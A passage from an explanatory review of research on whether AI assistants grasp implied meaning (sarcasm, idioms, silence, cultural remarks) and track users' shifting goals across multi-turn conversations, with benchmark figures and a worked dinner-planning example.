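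Gemini's lead over people is uncertain. Each language has only 60 questions, so a ten-point difference is six questions, and the human baseline comes from ten people per language at one university. Gemini may also have read scripts of *The Big Bang Theory* in training, since they are online. This matters most for humour, where the right answer is the original punchline, which a model might recognise even if a person could reasonably prefer another ending. Cao and colleagues shortened the scenes and changed the characters' names to make recognition harder. They also wrote the answer options for irony and maxims, so remembering the script would help less with those.

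The models' errors usually came from taking the remark literally, which accounted for 79% of their errors on the English purpose-written scenes and 66% on the Chinese ones. People made fewer errors of this kind. On irony in the Chinese sitcom, literal readings made up 76% of the models' errors and 15% of people's, although people made only 20 errors there.

Asking the models to consider what the speaker was thinking and feeling reduced the share of literal errors and raised the average score on the sitcom questions by about three points in English and six in Chinese. But the models also replaced some literal readings with other wrong ones, and Gemini's overall score fell slightly. General instructions to reason step by step slightly increased the share of literal errors.

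Cao and colleagues switched off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning to keep it from interfering with these comparisons, and they did not test the strongest models of the time. The scores may therefore understate how well the best assistants interpret a remark.

### Stronger models and harder remarks

More powerful models have not always scored higher, partly because they were tested on harder questions. *You Really Didn't Get That?* (Hong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on real comments from four Chinese social media platforms. Many of the comments were about contentious subjects such as bride prices, electric cars and taxation.

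Interpreting a sarcastic remark requires identifying its target and the speaker's attitude as well as recognising the sarcasm. Suppose someone captions a photo of a very expensive coffee "treating myself on a budget", and a stranger comments, "Stay strong." The comment is obviously mocking, but the reader still has to work out whether it mocks the café's prices or the poster's idea of a budget. Hong and colleagues found that models often noticed the irony or playfulness but got the target or the speaker's attitude wrong.

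The eight models drafted the questions, and human annotators rejected about a quarter of the drafts and corrected others. That left 4,735 questions with five options each. Each model was scored only on questions it had not written. The average score was 68.7%, and the best was 81.4%. People scored 90.8% on a random sample of 300 questions, so the best model's error rate was about twice theirs.

Surprisingly, the best model was Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model that beat both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The ranking may partly reflect something other than general ability to understand people. The researchers kept only comments that a model could plausibly misunderstand, so an assistant would probably misread fewer than one in five ordinary remarks.

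*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) keeps the words of a question the same and changes the scene. "Have you done your homework?" is an order when a father says it to his daughter playing a video game. When a panicked student says it to her classmates, it is closer to a confession that she hasn't done hers.

On 400 difficult questions, OpenAI's o3 scored 67%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 65% and GPT-5 62%, while people averaged 88%. The selection of questions probably widened this gap. Arai and Ren kept a question only if at least four of five annotators chose the same reading, which favours a high human score. They then picked the difficult ones partly because models and annotators had disagreed about them.

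Some of the mistakes in *DRInQ* came from reading too much into a remark. In one scene, an older sibling sees a younger one struggling with heavy groceries and asks, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People read this as an offer of help, but a model took it to mean that the younger sibling clearly couldn't manage. An assistant that often found criticism in kind offers would be as frustrating to use as one that missed hints.

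### Replies without words

People can also answer with a shrug or by saying nothing. In *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning*, Eo and Lim (2026) test whether models understand such replies. They wrote dialogues in which the second person responds only with silence, an emoji or a gesture. For example, someone asks for help moving house at the weekend, and the reply is "...", meaning no.

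People chose the right reading 91% of the time, compared with 76% for the best model, a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen, and 73% for o3. When the replies were in words, o3 scored 96% and people 99%. The models did worst when the reply was silence, averaging 45%, compared with 51% for emoji and 67% for gestures.

When the models erred, they often chose an accurate description that missed the point. One option for the request about moving states only that the second person is not responding, which is true but leaves out the refusal. A few worked examples in the prompt helped considerably, which suggests that the models had some of the necessary knowledge but did not apply it without the examples.

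Eo and Lim tested models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are older than those Hong and colleagues tested, so newer models may do better. They presented everything as text, with gestures described in brackets, so their results don't show how well an assistant reads a face through a camera. They also told the models to assume that both people were taking part in good faith, which made the silence deliberate, whereas a user in a real chat may stop typing for unrelated reasons.

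### Knowing about a subject and understanding a speaker

Carpenter's claim covers any topic, so it matters whether these abilities hold up when the subject changes. People can follow a speaker without knowing the subject, as with the friend who complains about a job in reinsurance. A model could have the opposite problem. For example, if an accountant looks at a client's expenses and says, "I'd love to hear you explain that one to the tax office," a model could be able to recite the tax code and still take the remark literally.

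A listener needs to know what an idiom means and also to recognise when a speaker means the words literally, and these two abilities can be measured separately. Someone who says "I've got cold feet" before a wedding is probably nervous, but someone who says it while standing in a stream may just mean that their feet are cold.

*Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) presents MIDI, a dataset of 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects. Native speakers wrote sentences that used each idiom figuratively and, where possible, literally. GPT-5 drafted short dialogues and answer options, which native speakers then corrected.

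Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the figurative meaning of 95.0% of the idioms when they appeared without context, but scored 75.5% when it had to choose the meaning that fitted a sentence or dialogue. Almost all of the difficulty came from literal uses. In Chinese, Japanese and Russian, it got 98.6% of the figurative uses right and 40.2% of the literal ones. GPT-5.2 got 97.0% of the figurative uses right and 35.2% of the literal ones.

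When asked what an idiom meant without any context, Gemini strongly favored the figurative meaning. This is a sensible starting point because people usually use idioms figuratively. But in Bayesian terms, the prior probability of that meaning seems to be so high that context often fails to change the answer.

Some of the questions may have been unfair. The annotators chose the final answer options while revising the dialogues, and Almheiri and colleagues warn that the literal option may not always fit the separate sentences, especially in Japanese. But models also did badly on literal uses overall, and people scored 94% on a sample of the same questions, so poor options are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

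There is much less evidence about how well systems interpret remarks on particular subjects, such as medicine, plumbing or divorce. Researchers have mostly sorted their test questions by type of remark or by language, so the tests would be unlikely to reveal whether a model regularly misunderstood people on one subject.

### Languages, dialects and customs

The evidence on languages is better. Almheiri and colleagues compared people with models on a random tenth of the idioms in nine of the languages and dialects they studied. For each one, the table gives the highest score by a proprietary model and the highest by an open model, meaning one that anyone can download.

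| Language or dialect | People | Best proprietary model | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Indonesian | 91% | 88% | 88% |
| Yoruba | 96% | 89% | 23% |
| Egyptian Arabic | 92% | 83% | 75% |
| Emirati Arabic | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Minangkabau (Indonesia) | 96% | 82% | 63% |
| Japanese | 88% | 71% | 69% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 89% | 62% | 65% |
| Russian | 99% | 65% | 86% |

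On average, people scored 94%, the best proprietary models 81% and the best open models 72%. A shortage of written text explains only part of the gap. Russian has plenty of text, yet the best proprietary model scored 34 points below people in Russian and only seven points below them in Yoruba. Whether an idiom can also be used literally probably matters too. None of the Vietnamese idioms can, which helps explain the perfect scores in that language, and only a third of the Yoruba idioms can.

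The gap between models and people can also vary widely among dialects of one language. The best proprietary model was nine percentage points behind people in Egyptian Arabic and 27 behind in Moroccan. These figures are rough, because there were only about a hundred idioms for most of the languages and dialects. Still, an assistant may understand someone in Cairo better than someone in Casablanca.

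Models do seem to have gaps in their knowledge of less-written languages. GPT-5.2 recognised 97.8% of idioms presented on their own in the three languages with the most text, and 84.0% in the twelve languages and dialects with the least. The mix of training text may also matter. In *PILAPS*, the four models from English-speaking developers averaged 66.1% in English and 56.3% in Chinese, while the four from Chinese developers averaged 67.4% in English and 70.7% in Chinese. Gemini, one of the first four, was an exception and scored almost the same in both languages.

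Some meanings depend on customs that an outsider might not know. *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 578 questions in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, all written by native speakers. When a Tamil mother tells departing guests to wet their hands and go, she is inviting them to stay and eat. None of the models understood this, and some took it as advice about hygiene. An older Punjabi relative who tells a younger one that he looks thin is showing concern, but all five models took the remark as mockery. When a Hindi speaker politely declined by saying "Let's see, I'll try", they also expected her to turn up.

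When one of the wrong options was clearly the literal reading, models that answered incorrectly chose it 59% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Singh and colleagues tested mid-sized and small models and report no human scores on these questions. Many of the individual scores are based on only about nine questions, and a single native speaker wrote all the questions for each language. The examples are good evidence that models make such mistakes, but not of how often the best assistants of 2026 make them.

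Heavy use might not correct these mistakes quickly. India has the second-largest number of AI users in the world, but Singh and colleagues note that they mostly use it for professional work such as software development. Records of that work contain few everyday social remarks, like a mother urging guests to stay for dinner.

### Does multiple choice predict understanding in use?

A test that lists possible meanings helps a model considerably, because the list shows that the remark may have a hidden meaning and includes the right one. People talking to an assistant don't provide such a list, which is one reason to expect a model to do worse in conversation than on the test.

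*VakyArth* offers some support for this. Gemma-4-31B, the best model overall, chose the right reading from four options 86% of the time. Its score fell to 43% when Singh and colleagues instead gave it a remark and a statement, and asked whether the statement followed from the remark, contradicted it or did neither. All the models did worse on this second task in every language. But the statement contradicted the remark in 57.5% of these questions, so a program that always answered "contradiction" would have beaten Gemma. The models strongly tended to answer that the statement followed, which makes it hard to tell how much of the drop came from no longer having a list of readings to choose from.

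In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) had models answer indirect remarks such as "I don't know how to start this assignment", sometimes with a prompt that drew attention to what the user was implying. People rated the replies written with this prompt as more relevant and better, and preferred them more often in a direct comparison. This suggests that models do not always make full use of their ability to work out what someone wants in ordinary replies. However, the prompt also gave the model other guidance, which may have improved the replies for reasons unrelated to understanding.

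There is also evidence that the ability doesn't depend on having a list. *On the Same Wavelength?* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which a speaker gives a clue to a number between 0 and 100 on a scale between two opposites. For 70 on a scale from hot to cold, one person's clue was "early winter". The listener has to guess the number, and the researchers know what the speaker was trying to convey because they assigned it.

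The study used 100 such problems, with clues from people and 40 human guesses for each. The strongest models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came close to human accuracy. The scales covered subjects as different as sport, food and thought, so the study was also a modest test of breadth. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family, much as they usually do on multiple-choice questions.

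Low multiple-choice scores are therefore a bad sign for conversation, since a model that picks the wrong reading from a list is unlikely to find the right one without the list. High scores are encouraging but less conclusive. In the number game, people's guesses also varied more than the models' did, a difference that accuracy alone would have hidden. Variation among 40 people doesn't show that any one of them was unsure, but a model that settles on one reading where people would disagree has less reason to ask what the speaker meant.

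## Can they track what a person wants through a conversation?

Tests on single remarks give a model everything it needs at once, but in conversation people tend to say what they want a bit at a time. They leave out details that seem obvious or haven't occurred to them yet, they change their minds, and they don't always correct a wrong guess. People talking to each other deal with this partly through repair, which means checking what was meant, and they do it every minute or two. An assistant that doesn't check has to guess what's missing, and an early guess can affect everything that follows.

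### How an early guess spoils a plan

Suppose Priya asks an assistant to plan a dinner for six on Saturday. Her request is underspecified, meaning it leaves out something needed to fulfil it correctly. Priya hasn't said whether she wants to cook. The assistant assumes she does and proposes a slow-roast shoulder of lamb, with a shopping list. She doesn't object, because she hasn't decided whether to cook and lamb sounds nice.

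In her second message she mentions that one guest is vegetarian, so the assistant adds a stuffed squash. In her third she says her father has a train at eight, so the assistant moves dinner to six and tells her to put the lamb in at one. In her fourth she says she'll be at work until five. The assistant suggests roasting the lamb on Friday night and reheating it.

Every reply takes account of the latest message, but the plan is still poor. If Priya had put all four facts in one message, a sensible friend would probably have suggested a restaurant near the station. Because nothing she said directly contradicted the idea that she was cooking, the assistant treated each new fact as a problem with the lamb.

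*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same pattern in programming. A model makes an assumption about an ambiguous requirement and starts writing code. Three turns later, the user corrects the assumption. The correction is in the transcript, but the plan, the choice of files and the half-written program still follow the old assumption, so following each later instruction means patching work based on a misunderstanding.

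### Instructions in instalments

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured this effect by giving models the same tasks in one message and in several. They took 600 instructions from existing tests and split each one into pieces. In one arithmetic problem, a boy wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The split version opens by asking only when he will be ready for a snowball fight, and the other details arrive one at a time. A model that answers as soon as it knows the hourly rate and the target will get three hours, but the correct answer is five because some snowballs melt.

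GPT-4o-mini simulated the user, selecting which detail to reveal next and rewording it to suit the conversation. The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, issuing commands to other software, solving arithmetic problems, captioning tables and summarising sets of documents. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times on each of 15 models, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

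Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces over several messages, by 39% on average. Rewording the instruction explains little of this drop, because models kept 95% of their original score when they received all the pieces as a list in a single message. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting an instruction across just two messages was enough to lower scores.

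The caption to the paper's first figure gives the drop as 35%, without showing a calculation. In the detailed results, the percentage lost on each task averages 39% across tasks and models. Averaging the raw scores first gives almost the same answer, since they fall from about 67 to 40 out of 100. The 35% may be left over from an earlier draft.

An average like this could come from a few disastrous conversations or from small losses in many, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out. To find out which, Laban and colleagues compared the ten runs of each instruction. They defined a model's aptitude as its score at the 90th percentile of those runs, which is close to its best, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

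For example, suppose a model solves a problem in all ten runs when it gets the whole instruction at once, and in six out of ten when it gets the instruction in pieces. Its average falls from 100 to 60. Its aptitude stays at 100 because its good runs are as good as before, but its unreliability rises from 0 to 100.

Across the 15 models, splitting the instructions reduced aptitude by 16% and increased unreliability by 112%. The gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction averaged about 50 points. So the models could often do the task, but success on a given attempt was partly luck. However, the measure overstates aptitude, because on tasks with only right and wrong answers, a model that succeeded in two runs out of ten would still score 100.

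Laban and colleagues traced the failures partly to models answering too soon. The models filled in missing details with assumptions, then relied too heavily on their own earlier answers. They also gave the first and last messages too much weight compared with those in between. Two models that reason at length before replying, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. These two models' replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

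Repeating earlier information helped somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with complete instructions and 59.1 when they were split across messages. Its score rose to 65.3 when each message repeated everything the user had said so far, and to 76.6 when a final message restated the whole task. That was still well below its score with the same information and no earlier conversation, so someone in Priya's position would probably do better to open a new chat and give all four facts at once.

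### The same tasks on newer models

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) largely repeated the experiment in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*. They adapted 414 of the original instructions, covering four of the six tasks, and tested eight models. The average score fell from 91.7% with complete instructions to 55.4% with split ones, a relative drop of 40%.

That average includes some small and old models. The table below gives the average percentage for three of the models that Laban and colleagues tested (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and for three newer ones from the same developers (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5).

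| Task | Older models, whole instruction | Older models, in pieces | Newer models, whole instruction | Newer models, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 91 | 69 | 97 | 93 |
| Database queries | 94 | 44 | 96 | 42 |
| Software commands | 93 | 46 | 93 | 43 |
| Arithmetic problems | 89 | 69 | 96 | 72 |

The gap has nearly closed for Python functions but has not shrunk for any other kind of request. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent progress in conversational coding may have made models more robust on these tasks.

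The comparison is rough and probably understates how well the newer models do. Laban and colleagues ended a conversation as soon as the model answered correctly, so a lucky early guess counted as a success, whereas Chen and colleagues scored only the final answer. The newer study also used a different model to play the user and did not test the strongest models available in September 2026.

Longer programming conversations can still go wrong, at least with older models. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, over eight turns of changing requirements. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the programs lost something that had worked earlier in the conversation, and later turns rarely restored it.

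The loss is smaller for some other tasks. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) split up 750 questions that each required several facts, such as one about a film made by the person who voiced a certain character. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, software that searched a collection of documents for evidence. When the questions came in pieces, answers were 11.7% worse on average if the software searched using everything the user had said, and 16.3% worse if it used only the latest message. Like Laban and colleagues, they counted the best answer in each conversation, so that rule doesn't explain why their figures are so much lower than 39%.

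### Changes of mind

People also suggest things and then change their minds. If Priya says, "Maybe a barbecue? No, forget it," she won't expect charcoal on the shopping list.

Chen and colleagues tested this with four versions of each task. In one task, a chef buys 4 bags of onions, each weighing 50 pounds, at $1.50 a pound, so he spends $300. In the plain version, the user gives these details one by one. In another, the user also asks two questions about the number of bags without changing it. In the other two, the user suggests changing the number to 2, then either adopts the change, making the answer $150, or drops it.

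| What happens during the conversation | Average score of eight models |
|---|---|
| Details arrive one by one | 55.4% |
| The user also asks two questions | 51.0% |
| The user also suggests a change and adopts it | 49.9% |
| The user also suggests a change and drops it | 47.4% |

Suggestions that the user made and then withdrew hurt the models' performance most, even though they left the task unchanged. In one case, the user suggested that a worker earned $0.90 per task instead of $0.80, then said the revision didn't work. GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 anyway. Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake with a household budget, keeping the old car payment after the user had approved a new one.

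The researchers looked at problems that a model had solved in the plain version but got wrong after the user made a suggestion. Across ten models, when the user had dropped the suggestion, it still appeared in 60% of these wrong answers. When the user had adopted the change, the old requirement still appeared in 31%. Scores fell further when the user changed their mind repeatedly. After the user made and dropped four suggestions, four models scored an average of 20.8 points lower than in the plain version.

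Some of the inserted messages were odd, such as a user asking why the number of onion bags was important, and real people might not cause quite this kind of confusion. But people normally consider and reject options when they plan, so the problem with dropped suggestions is likely to affect ordinary use.

### Models notice ambiguity but seldom ask

The assistant could have avoided the lamb by asking Priya whether she wanted to cook. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested whether models fail to ask such questions because they don't notice the ambiguity. It used 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which had more than one reasonable interpretation. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014.

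Su and Cardie asked ten models whether each question was ambiguous, and most recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they gave the models the questions to answer, the models nearly always answered. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so for at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding relevant passages from Wikipedia made all the models less likely to ask for clarification.

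Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so they were worse at recognizing ambiguity than they appear. Su and Cardie tested older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and asked them for answers, which may have made the models less likely to reply with a question.

Newer models behave similarly, though. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 ambiguous questions about facts, databases and charts. For example, "senior employees" could mean the oldest, the highest-ranking or the longest-serving. Without special instructions, the models usually picked a meaning and answered straight away. Depending on the model and the type of question, only 19% to 38% of conversations had no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions.

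Su and Cardie attribute the habit of answering instead of asking to training. If the people who rate replies favour a confident answer over a clarifying question, a model will learn to answer.

### When a question is worth asking

Asking isn't always better. Suppose an assistant's best guess is right with probability *p*, a wrong guess costs the user *W* minutes, and a question costs *Q* minutes. If the user's reply would settle the matter, asking saves time on average when

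(1 − *p*) × *W* > *Q*.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that Priya wants to cook, and a cooking plan would waste ten minutes of her time if she doesn't. Guessing would then waste three minutes on average, while answering a question takes a few seconds, so the assistant should ask. If she wants a film recommendation and can reject a bad one in ten seconds, the assistant should just suggest something, even if there is about a 50% chance that it's wrong. The calculation changes again if the assistant is about to pay for a table that she can't cancel, because a wrong guess would also waste money.

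Dutta and colleagues show what happens when a model asks too readily. The table gives GPT-5.4's results on the factual questions under three sets of instructions. The researchers wrote the last set after using an automated tool to find recurring mistakes in 600 conversations.

| Instructions to the model | Correct in the end | Average length in turns | Wrong assumptions per conversation | Repeated questions per conversation | Conversations without these faults or irrelevant questions |
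|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about ambiguity | 63.5% | 1.9 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 31.8% |
| Ask whenever the request is ambiguous | 59.8% | 4.2 | 0.28 | 1.83 | 24.6% |
| Detailed advice on when to ask | 64.7% | 2.1 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 39.5% |

Telling the model to ask whenever it found ambiguity cut wrong assumptions by about two-thirds, but conversations became more than twice as long and the model kept returning to things the user had already settled. Detailed advice produced a better balance, but about 60% of conversations still contained a fault, and the final answers were hardly more accurate than with no advice.

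Accuracy changed so little partly because the simulated user in this study corrected every wrong assumption, and a model that guessed wrong could try again. Real people may give up, or not notice the mistake until the assistant has acted on it.

### Goals that move without notice

*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Drift-Bench++, a test built around users who communicate badly and run out of patience. The model shops online and handles customer service for a shop and an airline, where it can change orders or bookings. The researchers altered each request so that it no longer matched what the user wanted, for example by removing a requirement or replacing it with a wrong one. They then ran the true and altered requests to confirm that the change had the intended effect.

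Each simulated user has limited patience. A question uses up some of it, and a proposal that the user rejects uses up more. When too little is left for another question, the model has to act on the information it has.

The user's goal can also change during the conversation. They may lose patience, or a question may make them reconsider, as when someone asked about colour realises they would prefer blue. The user doesn't state the new goal in full, so the model has to ask about it. For example, Priya might decide halfway through that she'd rather eat out, but mention only that her kitchen is a mess.

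The table shows how often the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro achieved what the user wanted by the end. "Simple asking" refers to a basic method called Just Ask. The last column gives the highest score among the ten methods that allowed questions.

| Setting | Never asks | Simple asking | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 52.5% | 54.8% | 58.0% |
| Shop customer service | 49.9% | 67.6% | 71.6% |
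| Airline customer service | 46.6% | 55.3% | 59.5% |

Asking questions helped far more in customer service than in shopping. Zhang and colleagues say this is because a misunderstanding is more serious when the model can change someone's order or booking. One method that asked badly scored 45.6% on the shopping tasks, seven points below the model that never asked.

The model often had to guess even after asking questions. With simple asking in the shopping tasks, only about 36% of its questions were about something it still needed to know. It succeeded in 19% of tasks after finding out everything the user had left unsaid, and in another 31% without finding it all out.

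Models succeeded less often when the user's goal changed without the user saying so, but asking questions still helped. In the shop's customer service tasks, the model that never asked succeeded 33% of the time after the goal changed, compared with 56% for a model using a simple method of asking. The best method in each setting still failed in at least 28% of all tasks.

### Are the simulated users realistic?

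All these experiments simulate users with software, and if the software is less helpful than real people, the results will understate assistants' ability. Laban and colleagues designed their simulated user to supply the next detail, but real users, like those in the WildChat conversations, often say what was wrong with the last answer.

But simulated users can also be too helpful. Laban and colleagues point out that their simulated users always supplied all the necessary information by the end and never strayed from the subject. They think their results probably understate the problem in real use. Dutta and colleagues found that an ordinary simulated user sometimes gave away hints or accepted an answer that didn't match its assigned goal.

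An assistant's score can depend heavily on which model simulates the user. GPT-5.4 was right 63% of the time when GPT-5 played an ordinary simulated user, but only 45% of the time when the much smaller Phi-4 did. When Dutta and colleagues restricted the simulated user to a fixed list of preferences, both scores were about 62%. The restriction makes the test more consistent, but they say it doesn't reproduce the variety of real users.

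Zhang and colleagues checked their test against 16,596 real sessions, collected over ten weeks, from an assistant that carries out tasks for people. Two judges compared what users said with a record of what they wanted. Of the sessions on which the judges strictly agreed, 23.7% showed some mismatch. The sessions included all four broad kinds of miscommunication in Drift-Bench++ and all four kinds of shift in goals. Sessions with a mismatch required more steps and received lower ratings.

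This is good evidence that the problems occur in real use. It doesn't show that real people are as unhelpful as the simulated ones, or that assistants fail them as often. The simulated tasks all start with a faulty request, but roughly three-quarters of the real sessions had no mismatch. The 23.7% is also uncertain because it leaves out sessions the judges disagreed on, which may be the hardest to interpret. The extra steps and lower ratings may partly reflect harder tasks, which are probably also harder to explain.

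There is also no fair comparison with people. The 39% drop is measured against each model's own performance under easier conditions. A human assistant given an instruction in five pieces would presumably make some mistakes too, so the drop doesn't show how far models are from matching an attentive stranger.

### Training models to listen and ask

Developers can train a model to make better use of what users have already said. CollabLLM (Wu et al., 2025) aimed to turn models from passive responders into active collaborators. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) describes a later method that uses two copies of the same model. The teacher copy receives the whole task in one message, the student copy receives it spread across a conversation, and training pushes the student's answers towards the teacher's. In conversation, small models from four families reached 92% to 100% of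 their single-message performance, and they largely kept their ability to handle complete instructions.

In the study of changes of mind, a similar method raised the average score of four models from 40.3% to 51.1%. The teacher saw the task as it stood after the user's final decision. The gain was 21 points for software commands but much smaller for Python functions. Some results got worse. Qwen3-8B, a small model, fell from 38% to 23% on arithmetic problems in which the user had dropped a suggestion.

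These results suggest that training can reverse much of the loss in conversation, since the models could already do the tasks from a single message. So far the evidence comes mainly from small models and simulated conversations. This training also teaches a model to use the information it has been given, so it won't help if Priya never says whether she wants to cook.

Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, trained a model to decide when to ask and what to ask about. Their method starts by giving the same request to several different models and grouping the answers by meaning. If *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*, the uncertainty is the entropy

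*E* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*,

which is zero when all the answers agree and grows as they spread out. Suppose five models respond to "Where should I take my parents on Sunday?" Three suggest lunch, one a museum and one a walk. Using natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.95. CLAIM treats anything of 0.45 or more as a sign that the assistant should ask, though it also has a model judge whether the request itself is missing something, and another settle any disagreement.

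CLAIM chooses a question by simulating a reply to each candidate and collecting the models' new answers. If four models suggest lunch and one suggests a museum after learning whether the parents can walk far, the entropy falls to 0.50, a gain of 0.45. If learning the parents' favourite colour doesn't change the answers, the gain is zero. CLAIM keeps the question with the largest gain as a training example, then rewards a single model for making similar decisions. Yang and colleagues report that this model learned a stable way of asking questions without any examples labelled by people.

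The method depends on models disagreeing when a request is unclear. If all five assumed that Priya wanted to cook, their agreement would make her request look complete, although the check for missing information might still catch the problem. Dutta and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 often chose the best-known interpretation, such as the American version of something when the user meant the British one. Models trained on similar text may well share such defaults.

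A model also has to know about an alternative before it can ask about it. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone asking who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows only the 2016 film will answer "Scarlett Johansson" and have no reason to ask which film the person meant. Knowing both would let it ask, though it still couldn't tell from the question alone. More capable models generally knew more of the possible answers to questions like this, but even the strongest one tested missed many.

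## Does a long history with one person help?

Heavy use can also mean one person talking to the same assistant for years. Alexa's logs and WildChat pooled the words of many strangers, which can teach an assistant how people generally phrase things. One person's history could give it personal common ground, the kind that lets an old friend understand "the usual".

### What the words leave out

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that such a history can do something that a larger model can't. They split success into working out what the user wants and then doing it:

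P(*R* | *C*) = Σ P(*R* | *I*) × P(*I* | *C*).

*C* is the conversation so far, *R* is a response such as the right booking, and *I* is an intent, or something the user might want. The sum covers every possible *I*. The formula assumes that once a model has settled on an intent, the rest of the conversation doesn't affect how well the model carries it out.

Suppose Priya tells a new assistant, "Book the usual," and could equally well mean any of eight restaurants. If the assistant makes 96% of bookings correctly when it knows the restaurant, but has to guess this one, its chance of making the booking she wants is 0.96 × 1/8, or 12%. Flawless booking would raise that only to 12.5%.

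Information theory measures this kind of uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a question with two equally likely answers, such as whether a fair coin will land heads. Eight equally likely restaurants leave 3 bits, because three yes-or-no answers can narrow eight options to four, then two, then one. When the chances are unequal, uncertainty is calculated with the entropy formula that CLAIM uses, with logarithms to base 2.

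Now suppose Priya's past bookings put a 90% chance on one restaurant and spread the other 10% evenly over the remaining seven. The uncertainty is

−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂(0.1/7) ≈ 0.14 + 0.61 = 0.75 bits.

The history has removed 2.25 bits of uncertainty and raised the chance of the right booking from 12% to 86%. A larger model could not have got that information from the words "the usual", because they don't contain it. Liu and colleagues say that a model in this position falls back on what an "average user" would want, and that making it larger only improves its picture of that user.

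The argument is sound so far, but it applies only if the conversation is over. The assistant could ask "Which restaurant?" and remove all 3 bits of uncertainty in a few seconds. Liu and colleagues leave out clarifying questions because users usually expect an immediate answer. That's a good reason to ask sparingly, but it doesn't limit what an assistant can find out.

A history can also mislead in a particular case, although on average a listener who weighs it correctly can't be worse off for having it. If Priya switched last month to one of the other seven restaurants, an assistant that still gives that restaurant a 1.4% chance predicts her choice less accurately than one with no history. The surprise in an outcome is −log₂ of the probability the listener gave it, so her choice carries 6.1 bits of surprise for the first assistant and 3 for the second.

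### A history that belongs to nobody

The experiment in the same paper doesn't test this argument well. Liu and colleagues took four of the tasks that Laban and colleagues had split across several messages, and added a second model, called a mediator, which rewrites the conversation as one complete request before the assistant answers. To guide the mediator, they had a model compare failed conversations with the original instructions and write general rules. Five of these pairs for each kind of task stood in for the user's history.

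| Model | Whole instruction | In pieces | Share of score lost | In pieces, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 38% | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 48% | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 36% | 81.9 |

(The four task scores behind GPT-5.2's 92.7 actually average 91.1, which makes little difference.)

The mediator recovered more than half of the loss for every model, but its examples came from benchmark tasks and contained no individual's habits. One of its rules was to collect all the numbers the user had given and ignore the assistant's replies, which would be sensible with any user. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the model usually had the facts already. Their result is good evidence for restating a task in full, but it is little evidence on whether knowing the person who set the task helps.

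They also tried Mem0, a program that stores facts about a user and retrieves them later. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6 to 56.5, and they concluded that remembering is not understanding. That may be true, but Mem0 probably had little to retrieve that wasn't already in the conversation.

They also cite Laban and colleagues' results, which they say show that models of every size lose about 60% of their score when instructions arrive in pieces. They attribute this loss to a picture of the average user that all the models share. But in their introduction they give the loss in the same experiments as about 30%.

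Neither 60% nor 30% matches the average loss of 39%. The 60% is probably the share of their score that the models kept, which was about 61%. The 30% may be a rough figure for the drop in points. The loss isn't very constant either. It ranges from 36% to 48% in the table above, and the newer models that Chen and colleagues tested lost almost nothing on Python functions.

### Habits and one-off details

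*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is a much better test, in which the assistant has a long history to consult and a user to ask. It simulates an iPhone with 26 apps for an invented person, Jordan Avery, and a log of 3,051 past events such as bookings, messages and workouts. Each of the 130 requests leaves something out. When Jordan says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the assistant can find the restaurant in the log, but only Jordan knows the time and the number of guests. A language model plays Jordan and answers only what the assistant asks.

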